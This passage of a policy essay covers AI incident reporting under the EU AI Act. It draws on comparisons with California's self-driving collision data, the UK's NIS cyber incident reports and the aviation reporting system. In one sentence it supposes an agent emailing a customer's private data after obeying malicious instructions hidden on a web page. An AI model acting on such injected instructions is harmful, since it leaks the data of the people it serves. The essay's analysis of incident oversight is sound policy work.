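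News reports rarely explain causes either. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs, its written reasoning and details of the tools it used. Suppose an agent emails a customer's private data to a stranger. It may have misunderstood its instructions, or it may have followed malicious ones hidden on a web page. These failures need different fixes, but a news report often won't contain enough detail to distinguish them. An authority could obtain the logs under a mandatory scheme, but only if it asks for them and developers have kept them.

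### A test on California's self-driving cars

California gives researchers an unusual chance to check a news-based database against mandatory reports. Companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads must report collisions within ten days and the miles they drive every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. (They count 85 months, although those dates span only 74.)

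The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.123. Allowing for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted every month into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", once using each source. The two results matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

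Part of the mismatch may arise because the database series seems to include some crashes outside California and some Teslas with a human driver supervising, whereas the state's records cover only its own testing programme. The researchers did better when they read the incident reports themselves and used what they knew about the industry. For example, they identified Cruise's arrival on California's roads and its later withdrawal. But they already knew this history, so this was not a blind test of expert judgment.

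For a mandatory AI scheme, the mileage data are probably the most important part of the example. Without them, nobody can tell whether collisions rose because the cars got worse or because they drove more. In the period with mileage data, the number of database incidents was flat while the rate per million miles appeared to fall, although that decline was not statistically significant. Article 73 does not require providers to report how often their systems are used. If reports about hiring tools doubled in a year, an authority would need to know how many applicants the tools had assessed before concluding that the tools had become more dangerous.

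### A test on Britain's cyber incident reports

A legal duty to report does not guarantee good data. The UK's NIS Regulations, which derive from the EU directive that preceded NIS2, require operators of essential services to report incidents that significantly disrupt those services. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, used 22 freedom-of-information requests to find out what reports the authorities received in 2024.

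Ali and Hicks counted 103 notifications, of which 30 concerned cyber security. Over a slightly different twelve months, the National Cyber Security Centre recorded 89 significant or highly significant incidents. They conclude that the regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents.

I would not be fair to treat that as a rate of illegal non-reporting.

The centre also deals with organisations that the regulations do not cover, and it classifies incidents differently. The 30 notifications also represent fewer than 30 separate attacks. Five came from Scottish health boards after a breach at one supplier, and Northern Ireland's government said that none of its eight involved a direct attack on the organisation concerned. Still, the comparison shows that official reports can give a very incomplete picture of serious incidents.

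The reports also gave little information about causes. England's health department knew that five of its incidents were ransomware attacks but held no data on how the attackers had got in. The drinking water inspectorate for England and Wales cited national security in refusing to describe the attacks. An earlier disclosure showed that 11 of 20 reports to the Scottish Government had missed the 72-hour deadline.

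The AI Act could easily repeat these problems, because it also spreads reports across many authorities. A common form with a few compulsory questions about the incident's cause would help. It would also help if authorities compared the reports with court cases, complaints and the news databases, and asked providers about any serious incidents they had not reported.

### Where the comparison with cyber security is weak

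The comparison works best for AI incidents that are also cyber incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's intrusion into someone else's computers. A CSIRT would know how to handle these.

A register like the EU's vulnerability database would be hard to build for ordinary AI failures. A software flaw usually has an identifier, a list of affected versions and eventually a patch. AI failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model, as Wei and Heim (2025) argue in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. A chatbot may give dangerous advice once in a thousand conversations, and nobody can be sure that an update has stopped it.

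Breaches of fundamental rights have even less to do with cyber security. Wei and Heim reviewed nine American industries with established reporting systems and found that most systems do not handle both safety and rights incidents. The AI Act covers both under a single reporting duty. Ruohonen's findings about CSIRTs are therefore little evidence of whether a market surveillance authority can recognise discrimination in a hiring tool. His product safety review is more relevant to how such authorities are funded and organised, but it excludes social and psychological harms.

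### Publishing reports or keeping them confidential

The main argument for publishing the reports is that other people can learn from them. A hospital could check whether a diagnostic system had failed elsewhere, and researchers could look for patterns that a single authority would miss. Ali and Hicks repeatedly had to explain to officials why the data should be released, and they now want reporting laws to guarantee researchers access.

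Confidentiality can make reports more candid. The standard example is America's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it and removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish those who file them. But the model does not always work in other industries. When American railways set up a similar system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

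AI Act reports will go to bodies that can impose fines, which gives companies a reason to disclose as little as possible. Wei and Heim note that few systems manage to serve both learning and accountability, and suggest that separate systems may be necessary. The EU could keep Article 73 for serious harm and let a body without enforcement powers collect voluntary reports of near misses.

There are also good reasons to withhold some details. An agent's logs may contain private conversations or trade secrets, and a description of a successful attack could help others repeat it. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information. Security is a weaker reason for secrecy when the incident involves discrimination, because knowing that a hiring tool rejected older applicants does not help anyone attack it.

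The CRA offers a useful compromise. When a manufacturer reports a flaw, ENISA adds it to the vulnerability database once the flaw is publicly known, a fix is available and the manufacturer agrees. ENISA must also report on trends every two years. A similar database for AI could publish a short entry for each incident, giving the type of system, the harm, the probable cause and the correction, while investigators kept the logs. Sharing the full reports among authorities would be less risky than publishing them, and would let a Spanish authority see that an Irish one had already investigated the same fault.

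Removing company names would do little to protect developers of the most capable general-purpose models, because there are so few of these developers that readers could often guess which one had reported. The EU would probably have to choose between publishing an entry that identifies the developer and publishing only combined figures, which would be less useful to anyone trying to prevent the same failure.
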